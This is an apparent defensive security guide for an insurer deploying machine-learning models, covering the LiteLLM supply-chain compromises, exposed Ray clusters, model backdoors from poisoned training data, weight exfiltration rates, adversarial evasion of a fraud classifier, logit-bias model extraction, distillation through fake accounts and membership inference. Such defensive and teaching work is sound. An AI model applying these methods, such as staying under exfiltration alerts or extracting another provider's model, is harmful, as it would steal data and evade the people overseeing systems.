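According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the malicious versions of LiteLLM were online for 2 hours and 32 minutes and were downloaded more than 119,000 times. At the package's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, there would have been about 258,000 installs in that time. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installs simply took the newest version. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives an exposure of about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because PyPI carried out the quarantine.

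The harm from the March attack lasted far longer than the exposure. In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, 2026).

A team can avoid most of this risk by pinning, which means naming the exact version of each package to install. The team also needs to pin the dependencies of the packages it chose, because these may otherwise still update. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions.

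A lock file covers the dependencies as well. It lists the exact version of every package, direct or indirect, with a hash of each file, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. The hashes matter because an attacker with a publisher's credentials could add a poisoned file to an existing version. In July 2026, PyPI partly addressed this risk by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to its announcement (quoted in Willison, 2026). PyPI also warns that the common command "pip freeze" doesn't produce a lock file, because it lists versions without hashes.

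Lock files need periodic updates, and an update can bring in malware. PyPI therefore recommends waiting a while, such as three days, before installing any new version. Three days would have been more than enough in March. The delay works because researchers and other users examine new versions in the meantime. It also delays urgent security fixes, so the team needs a way to make exceptions. Dependabot and Renovate, two popular update tools, skip the delay for security fixes by default.

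### Build systems and publishing credentials

A build system turns source code into a finished package and publishes it. It usually has permission to release software under the company's name, which makes it an attractive target.

The March attack began with Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner. Its maker, Aqua Security (2026), reports that attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version on 19 March. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without a pinned version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, add that all the build steps shared one environment, which also held long-lived passwords for publishing. The compromised scanner could read those passwords, and the attackers used them to upload their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI.

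Attackers had used a similar approach in December 2024 against Ultralytics, an image-recognition package. They got in through its build workflows and then obtained its PyPI credential, according to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024). They published four malicious versions, 8.3.41, 8.3.42, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46.

Short-lived credentials limit this kind of theft. With PyPI's Trusted Publishers, the build system proves its identity for each release and receives a token that expires soon afterward, so a thief who finds an old token can't publish anything with it. The insurer should also use short-lived credentials in its own build system, run each build step in a separate environment and pin the versions of its build tools, including the security scanners.

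### The second LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM followed much of this advice after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists Trusted Publishers, signed container images and a publishing account tied to one laptop in the office. Attackers still got the company to publish malware in October 2026. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) reconstructs the attack.

On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally included a master key in a file in a public code repository. The key opened an internal platform for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

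An attacker used it on 10 October, more than four months later. The agent platform needed access to GitHub, the service that hosts LiteLLM's code, so that agents could propose changes. Instead of giving the platform a separate account with few rights, staff had given it a token belonging to an owner of the company's whole GitHub account. The attacker copied the token and gained control of every repository. GitHub did not ask for a second login factor because it issues this type of token after that check.

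The attacker then added workflows to internal repositories to collect any credentials available to the build system, and obtained tokens from two engineers with rights to maintain the code.

Next, the attacker tried to make the release system fetch its source code from a different repository. The change needed an approval that the attacker could not get, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restriction. The release system now fetched its code from "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the genuine "BerriAI/litellm".

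Publishing normally also required approval from the account on the office laptop. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week to release bug fixes faster, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC on 21 October, and a container image followed at 11:46, according to Help Net Security. The malware ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. The company noticed shortly before 13:00. PyPI users were exposed for 1 hour and 44 minutes, until 13:23. The container image stayed up for 2 hours and 34 minutes, until 14:20, because staff had to wake the people with access to that registry.

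Cancelling the master key in May would have prevented this attack. A token limited to proposing changes would have contained it, because the attacker could not have switched off the restrictions. Keeping the office-laptop rule would have helped less because, as Jensen and Wang point out, someone with the owner's token could have removed it, though at a greater risk of detection.

Users could have kept the malicious package out more simply, by using a lock file made before that day or by waiting three days before installing new releases. For containers, the equivalent is to request an image by its hash, because labels such as "latest" pointed to the malicious image while it was online.

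Checking the signature would not have helped, since LiteLLM's own pipeline ["built, signed and published"](#) the malware.

The build record offered a better chance of detection. Help Net Security reports that the record for the container image named the source repository, including the extra hyphen. A reviewer could easily overlook the hyphen, but a program that compares the recorded name with the expected one would reject the image. The insurer can add this comparison to its intake checks wherever a publisher provides build records.

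### A backdoor that no file scan can find

A downloaded model may have a backdoor even if the publisher is genuine, the signature is valid, and the file contains only numbers. Someone may have planted poisoned text in the training data without the publisher's knowledge, and the backdoor would then be part of the weights that the publisher signed. A file scanner would not detect it, because such scanners look for executable code.

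Behavioural tests could in principle find a backdoor, but only if the tester tries its trigger. Suppose the trigger is two particular words in a row, from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 2.5 billion such pairs, and trying them all at 100 tests a second would take about 290 days. A three-word trigger would take 50,000 times as long. The tester would also have to recognise the harmful answer, which may look like an ordinary payment approval.

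The insurer can reduce the risk by choosing a developer that documents its training data and by testing the model with likely triggers, such as the insurer's name. It should still assume the model might have a backdoor and keep controls such as the $500 limit outside the model.

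## Securing the servers, accounts and model weights

The $500 limit and the other controls outside the model work only if nobody has taken over the servers that enforce them. These servers need the same protection as any others. Security+ covers network segmentation, patching, multi-factor login, secret storage, encryption and hardening, and a certificate holder can apply all of these to a machine-learning deployment almost unchanged. It is harder to find out which machine-learning tools are running and what each one allows a visitor to do.

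### What to secure first

The insurer's training cluster is a group of servers with graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Its data scientists work in notebooks, which are web pages where they write code and run it on a server. An experiment tracker records the settings and results of each training run, and often the model files too. The last two systems are the model registry and the serving endpoint, which is the interface that other programs call.

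The team should first secure the systems that run any code sent to them, such as the training cluster, where a single job can copy everything on the cluster. More people can reach the serving endpoint, but it only accepts requests in a fixed format.

| Order | System | What an intruder could do | First control | Next control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training cluster | Run code on every server and copy claims and weights | Block all access except through a login gateway | Switch on the cluster's own login |
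| 2 | Notebooks | Run code with a data scientist's access | Multi-factor login | Remove stored passwords and keys |
| 3 | Experiment tracker | Copy model files and read keys saved with the settings | Put it behind the same gateway | Separate the right to read from the right to write |
| 4 | Model registry | Replace an approved model | Let only the release program write to it | Limit who can download weights |
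| 5 | Serving endpoint | Exploit a flaw in the web software | Patch it and encrypt connections | Run it under an account that can read only its own model |

Before any of this, someone should scan the insurer's internet addresses from outside, on all ports (the numbered entry points through which a computer accepts connections). The scan takes a few hours and often finds systems missing from the inventory.

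Segmentation means dividing a network into zones and allowing only the connections each zone needs. The insurer could put training, the registry and serving in separate zones. The assistant's server needs to reach the payment system but the training cluster doesn't, so a firewall should block connections from the cluster to the payment system. A data scientist's mistake on the cluster then can't lead directly to a false payment.

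Machine-learning servers are a little harder to patch than ordinary ones. A training run may last for days, and a new GPU driver can break the software or slightly change the results, so teams tend to put updates off. The insurer can patch between runs. For an urgent fix, it can save the weights partway through training, patch the server and continue from the saved copy.

Encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk and as they cross the network. But the server has to decrypt them to run the model, so this kind of encryption does little against an intruder who controls the server.

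### A job interface without a login

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads machine-learning work across many servers. A user sends a job to Ray's job interface, normally on port 8265, and the cluster runs whatever code the job contains. Until November 2025, Ray had no login for this interface, so anyone who could reach the port could run code.

Security researchers reported five flaws in Ray in late 2023. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, fixed four and disputed the fifth, the lack of a login. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray's purpose is to run other people's code, so someone who runs code through the interface gains no new privilege. Users have to keep strangers off the cluster's network. Anyscale also feared that people would trust a built-in login too much and neglect network security, but it promised to add one as a further layer of defence.

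Attackers were already using the interface, in a first campaign that MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* dates from September 2023 to March 2024. According to Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, attackers had taken over hundreds of clusters, mostly to mine cryptocurrency on the GPUs. The clusters also held database passwords, private keys for logging in to other servers, and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack, Stripe and Hugging Face. Some of the Hugging Face tokens could have let an attacker overwrite a company's models and, through them, reach anyone who later downloaded them.

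The missing control was a firewall rule, which Security+ candidates learn about early. Machine-learning teams left it out for several reasons. Ray's documentation included an instruction to isolate the cluster, but many ready-made deployment templates opened the interface on all of the server's network connections. Industry experts who spoke to Oligo Security did not know the interface existed. Security teams got little help from their scanners, many of which ignore flaws marked as disputed. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, still lists it as disputed.

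The second campaign was larger. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), from Oligo Security, reports more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand during the first campaign. The figure includes decoys set up by researchers, so it is not a count of victims, and it comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks. Individual cases were still serious. One cluster had more than a thousand machines, and a separate server gave access to a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets.

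The attackers needed little skill to spread within a cluster. They had Ray's own scheduler run their program on every machine, as a data scientist would with a training job. They used only about 60% of the processors to avoid attention, and hid the mining from Ray's dashboard, which showed the GPUs as idle.

Anyscale is right that a login is no substitute for a closed network, but a closed network can fail too. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) describes a separate Ray flaw through which a malicious web page could reach Ray on a developer's laptop. The page's web address first leads to the attacker's server and then switches to the laptop, so the browser treats Ray as part of the attacker's site and passes on commands. The office firewall doesn't help because the request comes from the developer's browser. A login would stop the attack because the page can't read the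 login token.

Ray version 2.52.0, released in November 2025, fixed that flaw and added an optional login. Nine months later, CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are exploiting. Saglam advises teams to look for old versions in lock files, container images and long-lived notebooks. A lock file keeps installing a flawed version until someone updates it.

In December 2025, a second entry was added to the public catalogue of flaws because Ray leaves the new login off by default. The catalogue's managers later ruled that this was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model (OpenCVE, 2025). A vulnerability scanner may therefore report nothing on a cluster that runs strangers' code. The insurer should instead try to reach port 8265 from outside, or use Anyscale's free port checker.

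Ray is now starting to turn the login on by default, in version 2.59 for clusters on a single machine and, according to its development documentation, from version 2.61 for every cluster. All users share one token, which Ray stores as plain text and which never expires. When an employee leaves, the insurer has to restart the cluster with a new token and give it to everyone else. If the cluster runs on Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers, the insurer can instead grant and withdraw each user's access to Ray separately.

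### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025, the cloud-security company Wiz found about 30 internet addresses belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of language models. Most led to harmless pages, such as the chatbot and a status page. The researchers then checked ports other than 80 and 443, which websites normally use, and found two open, 8123 and 9000. Both led to a database that had no password. Fortune (2025) reports that the researchers found the database "within minutes".

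DeepSeek's database ran on ClickHouse, software that companies often use to store and search logs. Anyone could run database commands from a page in a browser. One table held more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January, with users' conversations and access keys in plain text. Wiz listed the tables but says it didn't run more intrusive commands. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it, but someone else could have accessed it before then.

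A password and a firewall rule, two controls from any general security course, were missing. A third, removing keys from log entries before storing them, would have reduced the damage. Programs should do this because far more people usually need to read logs than need the keys.

Wiz attributes the exposure to companies adopting AI quickly without the usual security work. This is an outsider's guess, but a plausible one. DeepSeek had become famous within weeks, and one of the two addresses began with "dev", which suggests that developers had set up the system for their own use. Such systems often don't get the checks that a company applies to its public website. A security specialist could have found this one without knowing what a language model is, but only if someone had asked for a scan of every port.

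### Accounts, keys and passwords

In both cases, the intruder could have used stolen keys to reach other systems. The insurer therefore has to limit what each key gives access to and how long it works.

Employees should log in with a second factor, ideally a passkey, which won't work on a fake login page. Programs can't answer a phone prompt, so they use service accounts, which belong to a program instead of a person. Each program should have its own. The training program needs to read the approved dataset and save new weights, and the serving program needs to read one model. If both use the same account, someone who breaks into the serving program can also replace the model.

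Cloud platforms can issue programs the same kind of short-lived credentials that the build system should use. If a program can only use a permanent key, the team should keep it in a secret manager, a service that encrypts keys, gives them only to authorised programs and records each use. Many teams put keys in environment variables, settings that a program reads when it starts. This keeps the keys out of the source code, but other code in the same process can read them. Lumelsky and Elbaz found that attackers took a production database password from environment variables on a Ray cluster.

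A data scientist trying something quickly may paste a key into a notebook and delete it later, but the key may remain in the saved output or an older version. The insurer can run a program that searches notebooks and code repositories for text that looks like a key. Someone must then delete any key it finds and also cancel it, the step that LiteLLM's staff missed.

### Shared graphics processors

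General security courses cover little about GPUs. Because GPUs are expensive, several jobs often share one. With time slicing, the jobs take turns on the whole chip, and the hardware does not keep their memory separate. Larger Nvidia chips also support multi-instance GPU, which splits the chip into as many as seven parts, each with its own memory and processing units. This isolates jobs much better, but gives each one a smaller share of the chip.

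Shared GPUs can leak data from one job to the next. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits described LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. These chips didn't clear a small, fast area of memory between programs, so a second program could read what the first had left there. The researchers used this to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user. The flaw did not affect Nvidia's chips. The insurer can avoid most of this risk by sharing a GPU only between jobs that are allowed to see each other's data.

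Containers add another weakness. A container normally can't use the host's hardware, so Nvidia's Container Toolkit, a helper program that runs on the host with administrator rights, connects the GPU driver to each container as it starts. In July 2025, Nvidia fixed a flaw that let a container image set an environment variable for the helper, which made it load a file from inside the container and run it with those rights. An attacker needed only three lines in the image's build file to take over the host and every other container on it.

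A CISSP holder knows about container escapes and to patch the host, but may not realise that the GPU driver and toolkit also need patching. The insurer should add both to its inventory and run only images from its own registry. Jobs that use customers' data should also run in a separate virtual machine, so that an escape from an experimental container doesn't reach them.

Confidential computing guards against a server's own administrators. The processor keeps a program's memory in an isolated area that they can't read. Nvidia extended this to GPUs with the H100, released in 2022. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the loaded software and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. A separate key server checks the signed hash, a step called attestation, and releases the key to decrypt the weights only if the software is the approved version.

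Confidential computing protects the weights from a curious employee of a cloud provider, but it doesn't fix a flaw in the serving program, which has to read the weights. It is also weaker against someone with physical access to the hardware. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that used a device costing less than $1,000 to record traffic between processor and memory and recover the keys used to sign attestation reports. Because the insurer's model is mostly public, the insurer can close its ports and remove its stray keys before turning to confidential computing.

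### RAND's attack routes and security levels

Most later work on the theft of weights builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation. The report describes 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. As Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* notes, the first category is running unauthorised code through a flaw, with or without an existing patch. The second is using stolen credentials. Others include weakening the system that controls access, entering the building, tampering with suppliers, and bribing or threatening employees. Only one category, which includes copying a model through queries, is specific to AI.

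The report also sorts attackers into five groups by their resources. It estimates how feasible each attack route is for each group, as Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* explains. Each security level corresponds to the group a company should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
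| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

The insurer should aim for SL2 and parts of SL3. A foreign intelligence agency has little reason to steal a public model fine-tuned on pet and windscreen claims, but a criminal gang might want the claims themselves, and a clerk might sell them. RAND wrote the levels for developers of the most advanced models, whose weights cost far more to produce.

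General security skills cover most of the lower levels. A follow-up RAND report states that the measures at these levels closely match industry best practice. The report also extends the scheme from weights to algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to train a good model, and lists 44 ways to steal them. Insights are harder to protect because they are spread across people's heads, messages and code, whereas weights are files that a company can keep in a few places. According to SecurityWeek, RAND's advice on weights centres on limiting and controlling access, with extra hardening to stop anyone from copying them out.

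In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach SL5, with work on hardware, software, staff and buildings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists more than 50 participants, including AI developers, chip suppliers and data-centre operators. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) claim only that this level "could plausibly thwart" the most capable states. Designs for SL5 include a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights, and an ordinary company can set a similar limit in its firewall.

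### How long it takes to copy the weights

The time a thief needs to copy a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. The insurer's 140-gigabyte weights file is 1,120 gigabits, so copying it over a 1-gigabit-a-second connection takes 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes. If the insurer caps outbound traffic at 1 megabyte a second, the same copy takes 140,000 seconds, or about 39 hours.

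An intruder may not need to send the whole file. They could first round the weights from two bytes to half a byte each, and the weights would still work fairly well. Teams also often store fine-tuning as an adapter, a small file of extra weights used with the unchanged public model. The table is based on a 400-megabyte adapter and 20 kilobytes per claim.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabyte a second |
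|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 39 hours |
| Weights rounded to half a byte | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 10 hours |
| Fine-tuning stored as an adapter | 400 MB | 3 seconds | 7 minutes |
| The 50,000 claims | 1 GB | 8 seconds | 17 minutes |

The cap therefore helps a developer whose full weights are secret, but it helps the insurer much less, because the insurer's secrets are in the two small files.

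The cap has almost no effect on the claims assistant while the assistant sends only text. At 2 kilobytes an answer, 100,000 answers a day total 200 megabytes, an average of about 2 kilobytes a second. But if the assistant attached a 1-megabyte PDF to every answer, the total would be 100 gigabytes a day, or about 1.2 megabytes a second. That exceeds the cap even if requests arrived evenly through the day, so replies would queue.

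Backups slow down the most. Copying a new version of the full model to another site would take 39 hours, and longer if it shared the connection with customers. The insurer could give backups a separate, faster route that leads to one approved address, and require two people to open it. A thief who controls that address could also use the route, so the backup account needs the same protection as the registry. Downloads such as security patches are barely affected because they are inbound.

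The cap has to apply at the point where the network meets the internet. If ten servers each have their own limit of 1 megabyte a second, an intruder who controls all ten can copy the full weights in about four hours.

If nobody is monitoring the traffic, a 39-hour copy could start at six on Friday evening and finish unnoticed at nine on Sunday morning. The insurer could set an alert for any day on which outbound traffic exceeds 1 gigabyte, five times the normal amount. A thief sending at the full capped speed would trigger it in less than 17 minutes. A thief who stayed just under the threshold could send 800 megabytes a day on top of normal traffic. Copying the full weights would then take 175 days, but copying the adapter would take only half a day and trigger no alert.

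For small files, it is better to restrict where data can go. An allowlist does this by letting a server connect only to approved addresses, and it would have hindered the attackers on the Ray clusters at several points. According to Lumelsky and Elbaz, the attackers made each server contact an outside address to confirm that their code had run, then download malware and connect to a mining service. The mining connection used port 443, like normal web traffic, so a rule based on port numbers would have let it through. The malware came from GitLab and later GitHub, which many companies would readily approve. The insurer should keep copies of the code it needs on its own network and leave both sites off the training cluster's allowlist.

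## Defending a model against hostile queries

A firewall can keep strangers off the training cluster, but the insurer's models have to accept claims and questions from the public, including attackers. A hostile query comes through the proper interface, from a valid account and in the correct format. The sender may want a wrong answer, a copy of the model or information about the people in its training data. (Prompt injection also arrives this way but needs different controls.) The insurer has to limit how much each answer reveals and how much harm a wrong answer can do.

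### How small changes get a false claim through

Suppose the fraud classifier gives each claim a score from 0 to 100 and labels it suspicious at 60 or above. The line between the two labels is the decision boundary. The false claim for $1,200 in the earlier example scores 64. Asking for $1,187.40 instead lowers the score by 3 points, and filing within two days lowers it by 4. Either change alone leaves the claim at 60 or 61, which is still suspicious, but both together lower it to 57, and the insurer pays.

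*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes an adversarial example as an input very close to one that the model classifies correctly, and warns that a model with high test accuracy can still fail on it. Ordinary test data doesn't contain inputs that someone has searched for to make the model fail.

The search is easiest for an attacker who has the weights and can calculate which change will shift the score most. An attacker who sees only the score can change one field at a time and see how the score moves. An attacker who sees only the label needs many more attempts. A claimant at the insurer sees only whether the claim goes through quickly, and has to file another claim for each attempt. The insurer should therefore keep scores out of its letters and customer website. This won't stop an employee who can see the scores, or a gang that compares the results of hundreds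 of claims.

The insurer can also make the classifier harder to fool by having it rely more on facts that claimants can't easily change, such as the age of a policy or a garage's history, and less on the amount and filing date, which claimants choose. Random checks help too. If investigators examine a random 2% of the claims labelled "ordinary", a gang that gets 100 false claims past the classifier has about an 87% chance of facing at least one investigation.

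### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist altered inputs. For each training example, an algorithm searches for the permitted change that most increases the model's error. The team then trains the model on the altered example with the correct label. The search must be repeated throughout training because each update to the weights can create new weaknesses. If each search takes ten steps, and each step uses about as much computing as an ordinary training step, training needs about eleven times as much computing.

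The team must first decide which changes to permit. Image researchers usually cap how far each colour value can move, for example by 8 levels out of 255, which a person would barely notice. That rule makes no sense for claims, so the insurer would have to write its own, perhaps allowing the amount to vary by 5% and the filing date by two weeks.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 image classifiers built to resist such attacks with ordinary ones. It measured robust accuracy, the share of images a model still classifies correctly under attack, using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories, the most robust model classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack. The best ordinary model classifies 99.5% of unaltered images correctly, but the accuracy of ordinary models usually falls close to zero under attack.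 On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the most robust model scored 78.8% on unaltered images and 62.12% under attack, even though the attacker could change each colour value only half as much as on CIFAR-10. The best ordinary model scores 91% on unaltered images.

Those comparisons somewhat overstate the loss, because the best ordinary models often differ in design from the robust ones. Bunzel compared models of identical design and found an average loss of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the test. The newest robust model in the comparison dates from 2024, and all the tests use pictures, so the insurer would have to measure the loss on its own claims.

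Whether adversarial training reduces total errors depends on how many claims are evasive. Suppose it makes the classifier wrong on 4 more of every 100 ordinary claims but right on 60 more of every 100 evasive ones. Total errors then fall only if more than one claim in 16 is evasive. Few insurers are likely to face that much evasion, so random checks are probably the better first step, unless a missed fraud costs far more than wrongly suspecting an honest customer.

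An insurer that uses adversarial training should test the trained model with several kinds of attack because, according to *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), a model trained against particular attacks can overfit to them. A general security certificate doesn't prepare anyone to run this training, but someone who has one can ask which attacks the team tried and how much accuracy the model lost on ordinary inputs.

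### Recovering part of a model through its interface

An attacker can copy a model without stealing the weights file. The simplest way is to send many inputs, record the answers and train a new model on the pairs. Someone who copied the fraud classifier this way could use the copy to search for changes that help a fraudulent claim evade detection, without filing a claim for each attempt.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered model weights. A language model's last layer converts a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In one of the models they tested, the list has 2,048 numbers and the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so the scores can't vary independently. Once an attacker has collected 2,048 full sets of scores from different prompts, every further set is a weighted sum of the earlier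 ones. The point where this starts reveals the length of the list. The collected scores also reveal the last layer's weights, up to a mathematical transformation that the attacker can't determine.

OpenAI's interface returned the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bonus to the scores of tokens they chose. An attacker could use a large bonus to lift four tokens into the top five, compare them with the token that normally came first, and subtract the bonus to find their scores relative to that token. Repeating this for a full vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries.

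The attacker needed paid access but no inside knowledge. Recovering the last layer cost about $4 for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage, both now withdrawn. For a version of gpt-3.5-turbo, the team spent about $200 to find the length of the internal list, and OpenAI confirmed the result. They estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost about $2,000 but did not do it.

OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggest removing the bonus option, or refusing requests that combine it with probabilities, since having both makes the attack about ten times cheaper. Hiding the probabilities isn't enough if the bonus option remains, because slower versions of the attack work without them.

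The attack recovered only one layer, and according to the paper, there is no obvious way to extend it to the rest. The insurer has even less to lose, because its language model is mostly public. It should still turn off any output option that its own programs don't use, because two options that are harmless separately may reveal too much when combined. A Security+ holder will recognise turning off unused options as ordinary hardening.

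### Why a limit per account misses large-scale copying

A rate limit counts the requests from each account or address over a period and refuses or delays any above a set number. The attack on ada was cheap, but it could take up to 20 million queries. At 60 queries a minute, one account would need up to 231 days. With 1,000 accounts, the attacker would finish in less than six hours.

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but a competitor can also use it to copy a model without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 667 per account. An Anthropic manager says in Fox News'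 *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that the campaigns lasted from weeks to months. Even if all the exchanges had taken place within 30 days, each account would have averaged only about 22 a day, no more than a busy employee might have.

The table adds later campaigns from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, with figures from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The last column is calculated as if all the accounts were equally active.

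| Developers Anthropic accuses | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | 16 million, assumed to take 30 days | 24,000 | 22 |
| Moonshot, later campaign | 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | 6 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 in ten days | 273 | 282 |
| Alibaba | almost 3 million on the busiest day | 3,500 | 857 |

A limit of 1,000 exchanges a day per account would have stopped none of these campaigns. A limit of 200 would have slowed Zhipu and Alibaba, but it would also have blocked some legitimate business customers. Even under that limit, Alibaba could have kept up 3 million exchanges a day by using 15,000 accounts, and Anthropic found a single reseller network with more than 20,000.

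The exact counts come from Anthropic's own records. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the case to argue for limits on chip exports to China. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) makes a similar accusation but gives the number only as "millions of exchanges/requests". Limits per account are weak regardless of who was behind the accounts.

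To detect such campaigns, a provider has to compare accounts. Anthropic noticed shared payment methods, identical patterns and synchronised timing. In one of its examples, a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless on its own, but suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. The US agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They recommend that providers share information, too, because copiers spread their requests across several of them.

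The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to users suspected of copying the model. This would be a bad idea for the insurer, because a customer wrongly suspected might get false information about a claim.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported early evidence that new defences had left copiers with about 90 to 99% less data. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic restricts the movement of Claude's written reasoning between accounts, screens requests with a two-stage classifier, and bans, caps or charges persistent abusers. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, a filter at the insurer would block about 100 legitimate requests a day. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the results rest on internal evaluations and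 that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold.

The insurer is an unlikely target for a rival AI developer, but it can apply the same lesson. It should limit both requests and tokens for each policy, bank account and device, as well as for each login, and monitor the combined use of all new accounts.

### Was this claim in the training data?

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. The stronger attacks compare the model with a reference model that was not trained on it. If the insurer's fine-tuned model predicts the wording of a claim much better than the original public model does, the claim was probably among the 50,000 used for fine-tuning. The attacker needs the text of the claim, the probabilities the insurer's model gives to each token, and a reference model, for which the public model is a convenient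 choice.

Researchers often measure membership inference attacks by AUC, the chance that an attack scores a random training record higher than a random record outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports AUCs below 0.7 for pretrained models under practical settings, even with strong attacks. Fine-tuned models appear to leak more. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826. On one dataset, its attack identified 19.8% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others.

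Whether that is enough to harm someone depends on what the attacker already suspects. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 claims, of which 100 were in the training data. At those rates, the attack correctly flags about 20 and wrongly flags 9. If only 10 of the 1,000 were in the training data, it correctly flags about 2 and wrongly flags 10, so most of the claims it flags were not in the training data.

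Some published scores are also too high because the training and comparison data differ. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes a speech dataset on which an attack reached an AUC of 0.938. A test that did not use the model reached 0.998 because the two sets of recordings sounded different. If the insurer tests its own model, it should take the training and comparison claims from the same months and branches, because otherwise the test may only detect that prices have risen.

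The easiest control is to return text without token probabilities, which removes the attacker's best evidence but not all of it. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.68 without access to the model's internal scores, which is clearly better than guessing but too low to identify many individuals reliably.

### Recovering text that the model memorised

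An attacker can also try to get the model to repeat its training data. They may only need to give it the opening words of a document and ask it to continue. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models memorise more as they get larger and as text is repeated more often in their training data.

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tried to extract fourteen books from four commercial models and recovered long near-verbatim passages in some cases. Extraction from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did not require a jailbreak. More often, the output matched part of the first chapter and then diverged from the real text. Well-known books are easy to extract because copies and quotations of them appear all over the web. Most insurance claims appear only once in the training data, so they are probably harder to recover.

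The insurer's usual data cleaning reduces the risk further. Removing duplicates helps because a customer may have sent the same claim six times, and models are more likely to memorize repeated text. Deleting account numbers protects them even against future attacks, because a model can't reveal a number that wasn't in its training data.

To test for memorisation, the team can add 20 invented claims, each with a random policy number, to a copy of the training data. The team then fine-tunes a test model on this copy, gives it the opening of each invented claim and checks whether it completes the policy number. If the model does, it could probably complete a real customer's number too. The insurer should also run a membership test, because *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* found no straightforward relationship between the risks that the two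 tests measure.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a way of training that limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from the finished model. At each step, the training program caps each record's influence on the weights, then adds enough random noise to mask any influence that remains. A number called epsilon sets the strength of the guarantee. Including or leaving out one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e* to the power epsilon, where *e* is about 2.718. Most versions also allow a very small probability that this limit fails.

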